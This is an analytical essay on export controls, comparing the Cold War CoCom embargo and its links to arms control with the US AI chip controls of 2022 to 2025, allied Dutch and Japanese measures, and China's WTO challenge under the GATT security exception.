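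The argument came back whenever Washington tried to widen the controls. In 1962 it pressed its allies to stop selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain ignored the request. The pipeline was finished about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe-making industry. Many Europeans suspected that Washington was protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that members blocked one another's sales until they could make the same product themselves. American businessmen thought that European and Japanese firms evaded the rules to win orders. The Office found little proof of either charge and warned that both might be unfounded. Still, even allies suspected each other of using security as a cover for trade, so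 it isn't surprising that Beijing suspects Washington of the same.

### Kissinger's linkage

Henry Kissinger, who became President Richard Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, made issue linkage a deliberate policy towards Moscow. Soviet leaders wanted American grain, credit and technology, and recognition as equals in nuclear arms. Nixon and Kissinger wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and restraint in Berlin and the Middle East. Kissinger planned to tie these matters together, letting trade grow only as Soviet conduct improved in other areas.

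In 1972 the sequence ran roughly as he intended. In May Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two arms agreements in Moscow. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, so that neither could hope to attack and then block the other's retaliation. As commercial rewards, Washington offered credit for grain purchases in July, and in October the two governments signed a trade agreement in which Nixon promised to seek normal tariffs for Soviet goods.

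Congress then set its own political condition on trade with the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which made normal tariffs depend on whether the Soviet Union let its citizens emigrate, an issue that mainly affected Soviet Jews. President Gerald Ford signed it into law in January 1975, and within two weeks the Soviet Union renounced the trade agreement rather than accept the condition. It still continued the arms talks, and in 1979 Brezhnev signed SALT II, the follow-on treaty. The dispute concerned tariffs and credit, however, not CoCom's lists.

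Relaxing the embargo in this period also had a military drawback. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) describe how the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their missiles, the weapons that the arms talks were about.

### Did Moscow demand an easing of the embargo?

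The texts of SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the later treaty on intermediate-range missiles contain no trade terms. The embargo came up at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, when President Ronald Reagan offered to share the missile defences that American scientists were trying to develop. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for the first afternoon, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, and said the United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories".

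Gorbachev cited the embargo as a reason to doubt an American promise, which is the kind of harm that the distrust prediction describes, but he did not ask Reagan to lift it. His condition was that both countries stay in the ABM Treaty for at least ten years and keep research on missile defence inside the laboratory. The summit failed over that condition the next day. Gorbachev kept tying a deal on intermediate-range missiles to the dispute over missile defence until February 1987, when he dropped the link and the deal became possible. Soviet leaders therefore did use linkage, but against the weapons programme they feared rather than the embargo.

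The record of one afternoon doesn't rule out that a Soviet diplomat asked elsewhere for the embargo to be eased. The recorded suggestion to ease it came from the American side. A former Carter administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the State Department had at times favoured looser technology controls to encourage Soviet agreement on arms. Other officials wanted to use the controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and American companies complained that nobody could plan around either approach.

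### The embargo and the treaties side by side

| Year | Embargo | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Members cut the lists by almost half | No agreement |
| 1972 | Value of approved exceptions rises from $56 million to $124 million | SALT I and the ABM Treaty |
| 1980 | Washington largely stops approving exceptions for the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan | President Jimmy Carter asks the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II |
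| 1987 | Toshiba–Kongsberg scandal | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |
| 1988 | Exceptions remain largely blocked | Joint Verification Experiment |

The last two rows are more informative than the early ones, because arms control advanced while Washington was enforcing the embargo strictly. The early rows fit a pattern in which arms control does well when the embargo loosens and badly when it tightens, but in 1980 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan caused both the tightening and the setback to arms control.

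In 1987 American investigators established that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to cut quieter propellers for submarines, which NATO then found much harder to track. Toshiba had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were supplying similar machines. The case showed how a factory tool can weaken a rival's defences, and Congress was furious with both companies.

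In December of that year Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. They agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors verify this. The scandal had given Washington a reason to enforce the embargo more strictly, but it did not persuade Reagan to abandon the treaty. Gorbachev was by then changing Soviet policy broadly, which probably mattered far more to the treaty than anything CoCom did.

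The Joint Verification Experiment followed in August and September 1988. Scientists from each country went to the other's nuclear test site and measured the power of an explosion there. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, which Reagan had pressed on Gorbachev at Reykjavik. Technicians lower a cable into the ground near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes it from the bottom up. They send electrical pulses along the cable to measure how quickly it is getting shorter, then calculate the yield from that. The two governments wanted to know whether they could enforce a 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, and both ratified it in 1990. They ran the experiment while the embargo was still in place. The measurements were limited to yield, and neither side had to hand over a weapon's design.

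### CoCom and the five tests

CoCom's members always gave military reasons for it, so by its stated purpose it was a security measure. Its legal basis gives a less clear answer, because CoCom had none of its own and the American law behind it, the Export Control Act of 1949, had several aims. A Phenomenal World review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls notes that Congress discussed the bill in terms of short supply, foreign policy and national security, largely in that order. President Harry Truman wanted to hold down prices by keeping scarce goods at home, and a dispute over edible oils nearly defeated the bill.

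The list of embargoed goods matched military use loosely in the early 1950s and more closely after it was cut in 1954. The match loosened again in the 1980s, when American officials wanted to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

CoCom's controls were largely kept out of political bargaining, mostly because the allies refused to let Washington use the committee for political ends. Washington bargained with its own national controls instead. In July 1978, while Moscow was putting dissidents on trial, Carter refused Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the following April, but Sperry-Univac was already losing the sale, and a French firm eventually won the contract.

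CoCom does worst on the question of who was denied, because its lists applied to whole countries, including civilian buyers. Exceptions were supposed to separate harmless users from military ones, but they relied on the buyer's written promise about how it would use the goods. An American official told the Office of Technology Assessment that such letters might achieve little, but that "it makes us feel good" to get them.

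### How far the comparison with China holds

Lind and Mastanduno argue that CoCom worked under much better conditions than today's controls on China but still leaked badly. Trade with the Soviet Union and its allies was never more than 10 per cent of the members' total trade, so most companies could do without it. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all important to the supply of chips or chip-making equipment. CoCom's decisions also applied to every member at once, whereas Washington now negotiates with governments one at a time, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stockpile.

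China is also a different target from the Soviet Union. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology. They obtained a great deal of it, but Soviet factories struggled to use it because managers were rewarded for meeting quotas and took a risk if they stopped production to install something new. Chinese companies compete in world markets and have been much better at absorbing foreign technology. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has produced advanced chips with older equipment, though with a higher defect rate than its foreign rivals. Jennifer Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the controls may even speed up Chinese innovation. That conclusion is less certain, because nobody knows how quickly Chinese firms would have advanced with free access to the best chips and tools.

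Their article is about whether embargoes work, but the differences they identify also matter for arms control. Moscow had little to withhold from Western economies, so it had few ways to retaliate against the embargo. China can restrict its exports of critical minerals, which gives it more reason than Moscow had to hold out for concessions before signing a safety agreement. The Soviet Union had also been under the embargo since before the first serious arms talks, while Chinese companies could buy the best American chips until 2022 and know what they have lost.

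The most important difference from AI is that the arms treaty and the embargo of the Cold War covered different things. SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and CoCom restricted goods such as computers and machine tools, so neither government had to discuss the embargo to verify the treaty. Verifying a limit on training large AI models would mean counting chips, the same goods that Washington is trying to keep out of China.

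## The October 2022 chip controls and the dual-use problem

The controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 7 October 2022 revived the argument that had divided CoCom over whether an embargo should deny a rival military goods or hold back its whole economy. That argument is harder to settle for AI chips than it was for machine tools, because an air force can use the same chip that a shopping website used the day before.

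### What BIS controlled in October 2022

The rule covered advanced AI chips, the supercomputers that contain them and the factories in China that might make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it without first asking for comments. BIS later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and chip-making equipment. According to a BIS summary, the restrictions on equipment took effect the day the rule was published, and those on chips two weeks later.

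Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the measure BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, which many AI developers then used, scores 4,992 and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so BIS evidently set the thresholds just low enough to include it.

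For supercomputers, BIS looked at the buyer's purpose as well as the product. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second and fits into 41,600 cubic feet. An exporter that knew certain chips or computers would go into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if it could ship the same goods to other Chinese buyers without one.

The factory controls applied to plants in China that make logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or comparably advanced memory chips. They also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence to supply or service such a factory, even if the equipment contained nothing American. BIS set a presumption of denial for these licences, but promised case-by-case review if the factory's owner had its headquarters in the United States or a friendly country, which spared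 South Korean and Taiwanese companies with plants in China. This exception fits a security aim, since those owners are less likely to supply the Chinese army, but it also protected allied firms' investments.

BIS gave mainly military reasons for the October 2022 controls. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals. It also cited the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. In 2023 it added automatic target recognition, unmanned combat systems and cyberattacks.

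The most specific evidence concerned supercomputers. China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors to build two machines, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and American officials believed that both were used in work on nuclear explosives. BIS had already restricted the university in 2015. BIS described AI's military uses more generally. It listed military tasks that AI served or could serve, but did not name a particular model or weapon.

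### From interconnect speed to performance density

Developers train a large model by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results after each step before starting the next. Chips with slow links spend much of their time waiting. With the 600-gigabyte-per-second condition, BIS tried to keep Chinese buyers from assembling large training clusters while still letting them buy fast chips with slow links.

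Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which does arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanges data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the H100's links in the same way and sold the result as the H800. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this one parameter.

Slow links between chips hindered training less than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had expected, because engineers can arrange training so that chips exchange less data. In October 2023 BIS reported that some chips the rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did, and it dropped the condition on links. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later said it had used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model that brought it close to the leading American developers at the end of 2024.

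After the change, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the strictest controls. Buyers could have got round this threshold by buying several smaller chips instead of one large one, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

Suppose a chip has an area of 800 square millimetres and a TPP of 6,000, giving it a density of 7.5. Cutting the design into three gives chips with a TPP of 2,000 each, far below the 4,800 threshold. But the area shrinks in proportion, so each chip still has a density of 7.5 and needs a licence. Cutting it into four gives chips with a TPP of 1,500, which fall outside the rule because BIS set a floor of 1,600. The buyer then has to package, connect and power four times as many chips, which costs money and loses some of their speed.

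The October 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips bound for China were as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |

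Nvidia's H20 shows how closely a designer can work to the limits in such a table. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold, so no row of the table covered it.

The revision also covered some plainly civilian products. BIS exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers did not design or market them for data centres, which spared most gaming hardware. But Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so sellers had to notify BIS before shipping it to China. CSET points out that the new system covered far more than the chips needed to train the most advanced models.

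In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with a model's weights. Chinese designers of AI chips depended on foreign suppliers for this memory. The same rules covered more kinds of chip-making equipment and restricted sales to 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, followed in January 2025.

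### Why AI chips are hard to classify

A retailer, a security company and an air force could all buy the same server. The retailer might train a model to predict which shoes a visitor will click on, while the security company trains one to find flaws in software and the air force trains one to pick out missile launchers in drone footage. The chips do the same arithmetic in all three cases, and only the data and the program differ.

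BIS therefore cannot set a technical threshold that lets the retailer buy chips but keeps the air force from buying them. CoCom's members could at least argue about how precise a milling machine had to be to cut a quiet propeller. With AI chips, the civilian customer may well need more powerful equipment than the military one, because a retailer with hundreds of millions of shoppers has more data to process than an air force with a few thousand hours of footage.

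It is also hard to tell from outside what a chip is being used for. An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and read the electricity meter, but can't learn from either which model is being trained. Even if the owner truthfully says what the chips are for, that may change by the next day, because the owner can load another program. Customers in other countries can also use an AI chip remotely, unlike the enormous milling machines that Toshiba sold to the Soviet Union, which stayed in one shipyard.

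China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove barriers between its civilian and military industries, makes the dual-use problem worse. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that trade with China was important, but said the policy had made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civilian ends. It also reported that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. BIS therefore bases its decisions on how powerful the chip is and which country the buyer is from, so civilian buyers such as retailers lose access along with the military. Judged by who is denied chips, the controls look economic, but a government concerned only with China's military might have written much the same rule.

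It is less clear whether such a rule keeps the air force from getting what it needs. One commenter on the rule cited research indicating that China's weapons mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded this for some weapons, but replied that advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design nuclear weapons. An army may also need only a few hundred chips to recognise targets in drone footage, and smugglers can supply that many. Training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, which are much harder to obtain unnoticed. The security case for the controls is therefore strongest for models that need very large clusters and weaker for many of the military tasks that BIS listed.

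Chips can also strengthen an army indirectly, by making the whole economy more productive. Suppose a country with a $20 trillion economy spends 2 per cent of it, or $400 billion, on its armed forces. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, after one year the economy is $100 billion larger than it would otherwise have been, and the armed forces get an extra $2 billion. After ten years the economy is about $1 trillion larger and the armed forces get an extra $20 billion a year, which is 5 per cent of their budget. By comparison, China raised its official defence budget by 7.2 per cent in 2024 alone. The increase in an adversary's wealth, which Gowa saw as the danger of trading with it, is therefore a weak reason for a chip embargo.

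The calculation may understate the effect because it includes only the wealth that AI brings a country. An industry that uses AI well also trains engineers and develops methods that weapons designers can use. Nobody can reliably measure this contribution, so officials who agree on the facts about a chip can still disagree about how much of its civilian use to count as a danger.

### Are AI chips strategic assets?

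Officials often avoid the choice between "security" and "economic" by calling chips strategic. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to give that word a definite meaning. They proposed that

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is how useful the asset is to the economy or the armed forces. The externality is a cost or benefit of the kind Gowa described, except that individual military services, as well as companies, may ignore it. Nationalisation is how far that cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals.

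An asset that scores zero on any of the terms is not strategic, because the terms multiply. Machine guns matter a great deal to infantry, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so there is no externality. A new brewing technique might be hard for competitors to copy, but beer has little effect on national power. Basic science benefits everyone, so it scores low on nationalisation.

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. Cumulative externalities arise when experience and scale keep newcomers out, as with aircraft engines. Infrastructure externalities arise when benefits spread to other industries, as they did with railways. Dependency externalities arise when a country relies on a few suppliers who could cut it off, as Germany relied on Chilean nitrate for explosives before the British blockade of the First World War. Ding and Dafoe conclude that chips have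 shown all three.

AI chips also score high on the other two terms, so by this test they are about as strategic as oil. Armed forces and companies both want them, and at the time of the October 2022 rule a handful of firms in the United States and friendly countries controlled their design and manufacture.

Ding and Dafoe count economic and military usefulness together under importance, so a high score does not show whether a control on chips is a security measure. The framework is more helpful for working out how a control might harm the government that imposes it. China's dependency on American chips gives Washington something to withhold, but withholding it gives Chinese companies a reason to find other suppliers. BIS acknowledged that its controls might give Chinese firms an opening to do so. The cumulative logic also favours selling as much as possible, because sales pay for the next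 generation of products. American firms had about half the world market for chip-making equipment, and Ding and Dafoe warned that if those firms stopped selling to China, European and Japanese firms could take the orders and grow stronger.

They thought the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI as a whole, and that policymakers were paying too much attention to dependency. They compared AI to electricity, which took decades and many further inventions to transform manufacturing. Chatbots have since reached the public much faster than electric light did, but factories and armies still have to reorganise to get the full benefit of AI. If this view is right, denying chips to a rival does less for American power than using AI well at home.

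Ding and Dafoe also studied American policy towards Japan in the 1980s, and one of their cases shows the risk of inferring motives from results. In 1986 Washington negotiated limits on imports of machine tools from Japan and other countries. Ding and Dafoe found that the main reason was worry about the defence industry, even though the limits looked like ordinary protectionism, since American toolmakers were too scattered to lobby effectively. But the limits served that security aim badly. They covered standard machines that many countries made, and even held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain who were making the United States less dependent on Japan. Some of the breadth of the chip controls could also come from a security aim pursued through a poorly designed rule.

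### Sullivan's lead and Yellen's denial

Three weeks before the October 2022 rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the aim of export controls. The United States had previously followed what he called a sliding scale, trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said this was no longer enough for advanced chips and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also rejected the division between domestic and security policy, saying that America's technological edge was a matter of both.

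BIS could pursue this aim by leaving its threshold where it was. In 2022 the A100 scored 4 per cent above the threshold of 4,800. The H100 scores more than three times the threshold, and Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, roughly eight times. Under a sliding scale, BIS would have raised the limit as chips improved. Because the limit stayed fixed, the gap between what American and Chinese companies could legally buy grew with every new product, until BIS began to make exceptions.

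In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, an April 2023 speech on economic relations with China, Yellen said that American security measures were "not designed for us to gain a competitive economic advantage" or to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation. She promised that Washington would keep them narrow and stand by them even when they hurt American economic interests.

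Yellen's first denial is compatible with Sullivan's aim. A government can want a lead in chips because it fears a rival's armed forces, and its companies may profit from that lead even though profit wasn't the purpose. The rule's costs to American companies also support her denial, because ordinary protectionism helps domestic producers by keeping foreign goods out, whereas this rule stopped American producers from selling to one of their largest markets. The commercial benefit, if there is one, goes to American AI developers, whose Chinese competitors have to manage with worse chips.

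Yellen's second denial is much harder to reconcile with Sullivan's speech. An export control can widen one country's lead over another only by holding the other country back. Sullivan had also described computing as a technology that multiplies progress across many fields. The policy was therefore supposed to work by slowing China's technological modernisation, at least in computing. Yellen's best defence is that the controls covered a few technologies and left most of China's economy alone, but BIS widened the controls six months after she promised narrow measures.

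When a commenter on the rule quoted Sullivan's phrase, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that his speech had previewed the policy behind the October 2022 controls. In the same document, BIS wrote that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures". It evidently saw no conflict between the two statements.

The difference between the two aims matters for negotiations with Beijing. If Washington's only concern were military use, China could in principle offer safeguards in return for chips, such as inspections of the data centres that receive them. But if Washington wants the largest possible lead, no promise about use would satisfy it, because China's civilian progress also narrows the lead. A Chinese official who believes Sullivan therefore has less reason to offer transparency than one who believes Yellen.

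### The case for an economic reading

Chinese officials argued that the controls were economic measures. The day after the rule came out, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance and hold down Chinese companies. When BIS tightened the rule in October 2023, China's commerce ministry complained that Washington kept stretching the concept of national security. China also challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization.

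American officials reply that the controls are broad because China's policy of military-civil fusion deliberately mixes civilian and military industry. They argue that China therefore has little ground to complain when other governments stop distinguishing between the two. This is a good answer to the charge that the breadth of the controls proves a commercial motive. It does less to answer Mao's charge about dominance, since Sullivan had openly called for the largest possible lead. He and Mao disagreed mainly about whether wanting such a lead is legitimate.

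The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. At a conference in New York in September 2024, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the American-led restrictions had become more economically motivated over time and were getting harder to justify on national security grounds. American officials were then pressing the Netherlands to limit ASML's work on machines already in China, including older models.

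Fouquet had an interest in the matter, since China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the first half of 2024. He could still be right, because restrictions on less advanced equipment generally have a weaker link to AI weapons. The security argument is that older machines can still make advanced chips. SMIC used ASML's previous generation of machines to make the processor for a 2023 Huawei phone, exposing each layer of the chip several times. That processor was far more advanced than Washington had meant to allow. An official who wants to keep China from making its own AI chips therefore has a reason to restrict those machines, whether or not that helps American firms.

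Another part of the case is the cost to American companies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, estimated in 2025 that American chipmakers would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if they were cut off from China completely, and that they would reduce research spending by about a quarter as a result. Because these figures assume a complete cutoff, they are an upper limit on what the controls had cost by then.

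Such losses are poor evidence of a commercial motive, although people who read the controls as economic policy sometimes cite them. A government that wanted to enrich its chip industry would not give up the industry's sales in China. ITIF argues instead that the controls may defeat their own purpose, because American firms need that revenue to stay ahead. Those who defend the controls on security grounds reply that some loss is acceptable and that Washington can make up part of it. In August 2022 Congress had provided $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research, and BIS said that the best policy would both restrict China and promote American and allied technology. Such subsidies strengthen the impression abroad that the controls are part of an industrial policy.

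### The Dutch and Japanese controls

American controls on equipment could achieve little if ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron kept selling to the same factories. Washington also had a commercial reason to bring in the Dutch and Japanese governments, because American equipment makers were losing orders that their foreign competitors could still fill. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023, and the Netherlands and Japan announced their own measures that March.

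The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote to parliament that the controls should keep Dutch goods out of military uses such as weapons of mass destruction, prevent unwanted long-term dependence on other countries, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Only the first aim is plainly a matter of security. Her letter did not name China, although the new licensing rules mainly affected ASML's sales there.

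Japan's minister of economy, trade and industry, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced controls on 23 kinds of chip-making equipment. He said that Japan wanted to prevent the military use of its technology and had no particular country in mind. Japan's stated reason was closer to Yellen's than to Sullivan's, and it gave Beijing less to object to. China protested anyway, because the controls threatened the same factories that the American controls did.

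Dutch and Japanese support for the controls is some evidence that the danger was more than an American pretext, since both governments accepted losses for their own companies. But it is hard to know how much they were persuaded and how much they gave way to pressure. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which gave both a strong reason to keep their own controls in place.

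In 2023 BIS also said it would submit the chip controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the successor to CoCom. Unlike CoCom, Wassenaar includes Russia, and its members decide by consensus, so Russia can block any control aimed at China. The United States has had to rely on separate arrangements with its allies, and each ally can define the danger for itself.

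## China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

On 12 December 2022, two months after BIS issued its chip rule, China complained about it to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main trade treaties and a procedure for settling disputes under them. WTO rules normally forbid governments from restricting exports but make an exception for security, so whether the controls count as security or economic measures has direct legal consequences there.

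### The ban on export restrictions

The oldest of these treaties, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), dates from 1947. Its Article XI forbids members to restrict exports to one another, expressly including through export licences, except by taxes and similar charges. Article I requires a member that grants an advantage to trade with one country to grant it to all members. The American rule appears to breach both, since exporters of advanced chips need a licence, and officials apply a presumption of refusal for China and of approval for most other destinations.

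Even this step is not certain, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. China has good precedents. In 1988 a panel, the small group of experts that judges a dispute, ruled against Japan because its officials took up to three months to issue licences for chip exports. In 1999 another panel held that any import licence that officials are free to refuse is a restriction under Article XI. The United States could reply that the drafters of Article XI had in mind only licences for sharing out a quota. When the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's limits on rare earth exports, they used Article XI against the quotas but not against the rules on which firms could export.

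No WTO panel has ruled on an export control that a government defended on security grounds. South Korea brought such a case against Japan in 2019, over chemicals used in chipmaking, and withdrew it in 2023. David Jaffe found that governments and WTO guidance tend to skip the question of whether a measure breaches WTO rules and go straight to the security exception.

### Who judges a security claim

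Article XXI lets a member take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, despite its other GATT obligations, but only in three situations. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern trade in arms or in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

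Lawyers disagree about how much discretion the words "it considers" give a government. The United States has long argued that they leave the whole decision to the government, so a panel can only note that a member has invoked the exception. On a narrower reading, the government judges what its security requires, but a panel decides whether one of the three situations exists.

For seventy years no panel had to choose. The closest case came in 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about the American export licences that became part of the Cold War embargo. It argued that the exception covered war material, and that practically every product would qualify if Washington could extend it to anything with "war potential". Members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 after little discussion of that argument. Cuba's delegate thought the complaint under Article I needed no answer, because the United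 States had justified itself under Article XXI.

### Russia's transit case

The WTO first ruled on the security exception in *Russia* (2019). After the conflict between Russia and Ukraine began in 2014, Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing its border directly. They had to go through Belarus, and Russia banned some of them altogether. Ukraine complained, and Russia answered only that the panel had no power to hear the case.

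The United States supported most of Russia's argument. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said the panel could make no finding, because no legal standard exists for judging what a state considers essential to its security. China, by contrast, urged "extreme caution" but agreed that panels could review the claim.

The panel agreed with China on this point. The three situations are meant to limit a government's discretion, and they could not do so if that government decided whether they existed. Outsiders can also establish whether there is a war or an emergency. The drafting history supported the same conclusion, since a 1946 US draft for a planned trade organisation would have let some disputes over its security clauses go to the International Court of Justice.

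The panel then defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not count. Under the panel's reading, a government may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and can't relabel a trade interest as a security one. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the government must explain what it is protecting. Its measure must also be a plausible way to protect that interest. Beyond these requirements, the government alone decides whether the measure is necessary.

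Russia won because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. Ukraine had argued that some of the restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that retaliation was part of the reason but still upheld the restrictions, because the agreement was connected to the conflict. An economic motive therefore does not rule out the security defence if there is also a security motive.

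The plausibility requirement is weak, but a government can fail it. In 2020 a panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari television network whose programmes a Saudi broadcaster had pirated on a large scale. Relations between the two countries had collapsed, and the panel accepted that security could justify making it hard for Qataris to hire Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible link between refusing to prosecute the pirates and protecting people from terrorism.

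### The steel and aluminium tariffs

In 2018 the United States put duties of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under a law on imports that threaten national security, the same law it later used for the chip tariff of January 2026. It argued that the armed forces and critical infrastructure depended on a healthy metals industry. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each complained to the World Trade Organization.

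In its *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary*, the Office of the US Trade Representative focused on the phrase "taken in time of" and argued that it describes only when a government acts. On this reading, a member could take whatever action it considered necessary during an emergency.

The panels reported on 9 December 2022. They considered the alleged emergency, largely a worldwide glut of steel, far less serious than war. The panel on China's complaint found that the tariffs breached the GATT and that the exception did not justify them (WTO, 2022). Twelve days later, another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". Washington had cited Beijing's suppression of rights there, but the panel held that an emergency requires a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states.

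Adam Hodge, an American trade spokesman, rejected the steel rulings. Third World Network quotes him saying the WTO has "no authority to second-guess" how a member responds to security threats.

The same tariffs came up again in 2023, when a panel examined China's retaliation against them. China had defended its duties as a lawful response to a safeguard, which is a temporary duty protecting an industry from a surge of imports. It lost, and according to Reuters' *US welcomes WTO panel report on China steel aluminum tariffs*, the US Trade Representative's office was pleased that the panel had recognised the American tariffs as security measures. That ruling is compatible with the 2022 panels' finding that the tariffs were unlawful, because the 2022 panels were deciding whether the tariffs met the conditions for security measures.

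### What China alleged about chips

China filed its chip complaint (DS615) three days after the steel rulings. It alleged that Washington was abusing export controls to keep its lead in science and technology, an aim stated in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act. It also objected that the rule covered civilian goods and forced other countries to follow American policy. China said the American control list had about 2,800 entries, compared with roughly 1,800 in the international arrangements, and that a trader might need as many as 29 steps to comply.

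Most of the case rests on Articles I and XI, but China also cited the treaties on services, investment and intellectual property. It claims, for example, that the controls stop patent owners from licensing their inventions to Chinese firms. China revised the complaint in February and September 2023 and again in January 2025, as the United States tightened the rules.

The United States agreed to talks in January 2023 but said that national security issues were "political matters not susceptible to review" at the WTO. According to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022), Hodge had already said the WTO was the wrong forum. Washington accepted Taiwan's request to join the talks but refused Russia's, citing the invasion of Ukraine. Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, noted in her letter to Taiwan's representative that Taiwan had put its chip companies'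 share of world revenue at 26 per cent. She repeated that WTO panels could not review security issues.

Jaffe reported in April 2026 that the case still had no panel, and the USTR's page on the dispute, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists it as pending. A complainant can normally ask for a panel after sixty days of talks, and the other side can block only the first request. China has pursued other cases. In February 2026 it obtained a panel against India over incentives for batteries and electric vehicles, and it later asked for another over solar equipment, as EIN Presswire's *Members consider Chinese request for dispute panel on solar, IT goods measures* describes.

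### Appeals that nobody can hear

China may have held back partly because the United States could prevent any ruling from taking effect. A panel's report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they can't do so during an appeal. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unresolved. In The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's head, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, says that such an appeal "goes into the void".

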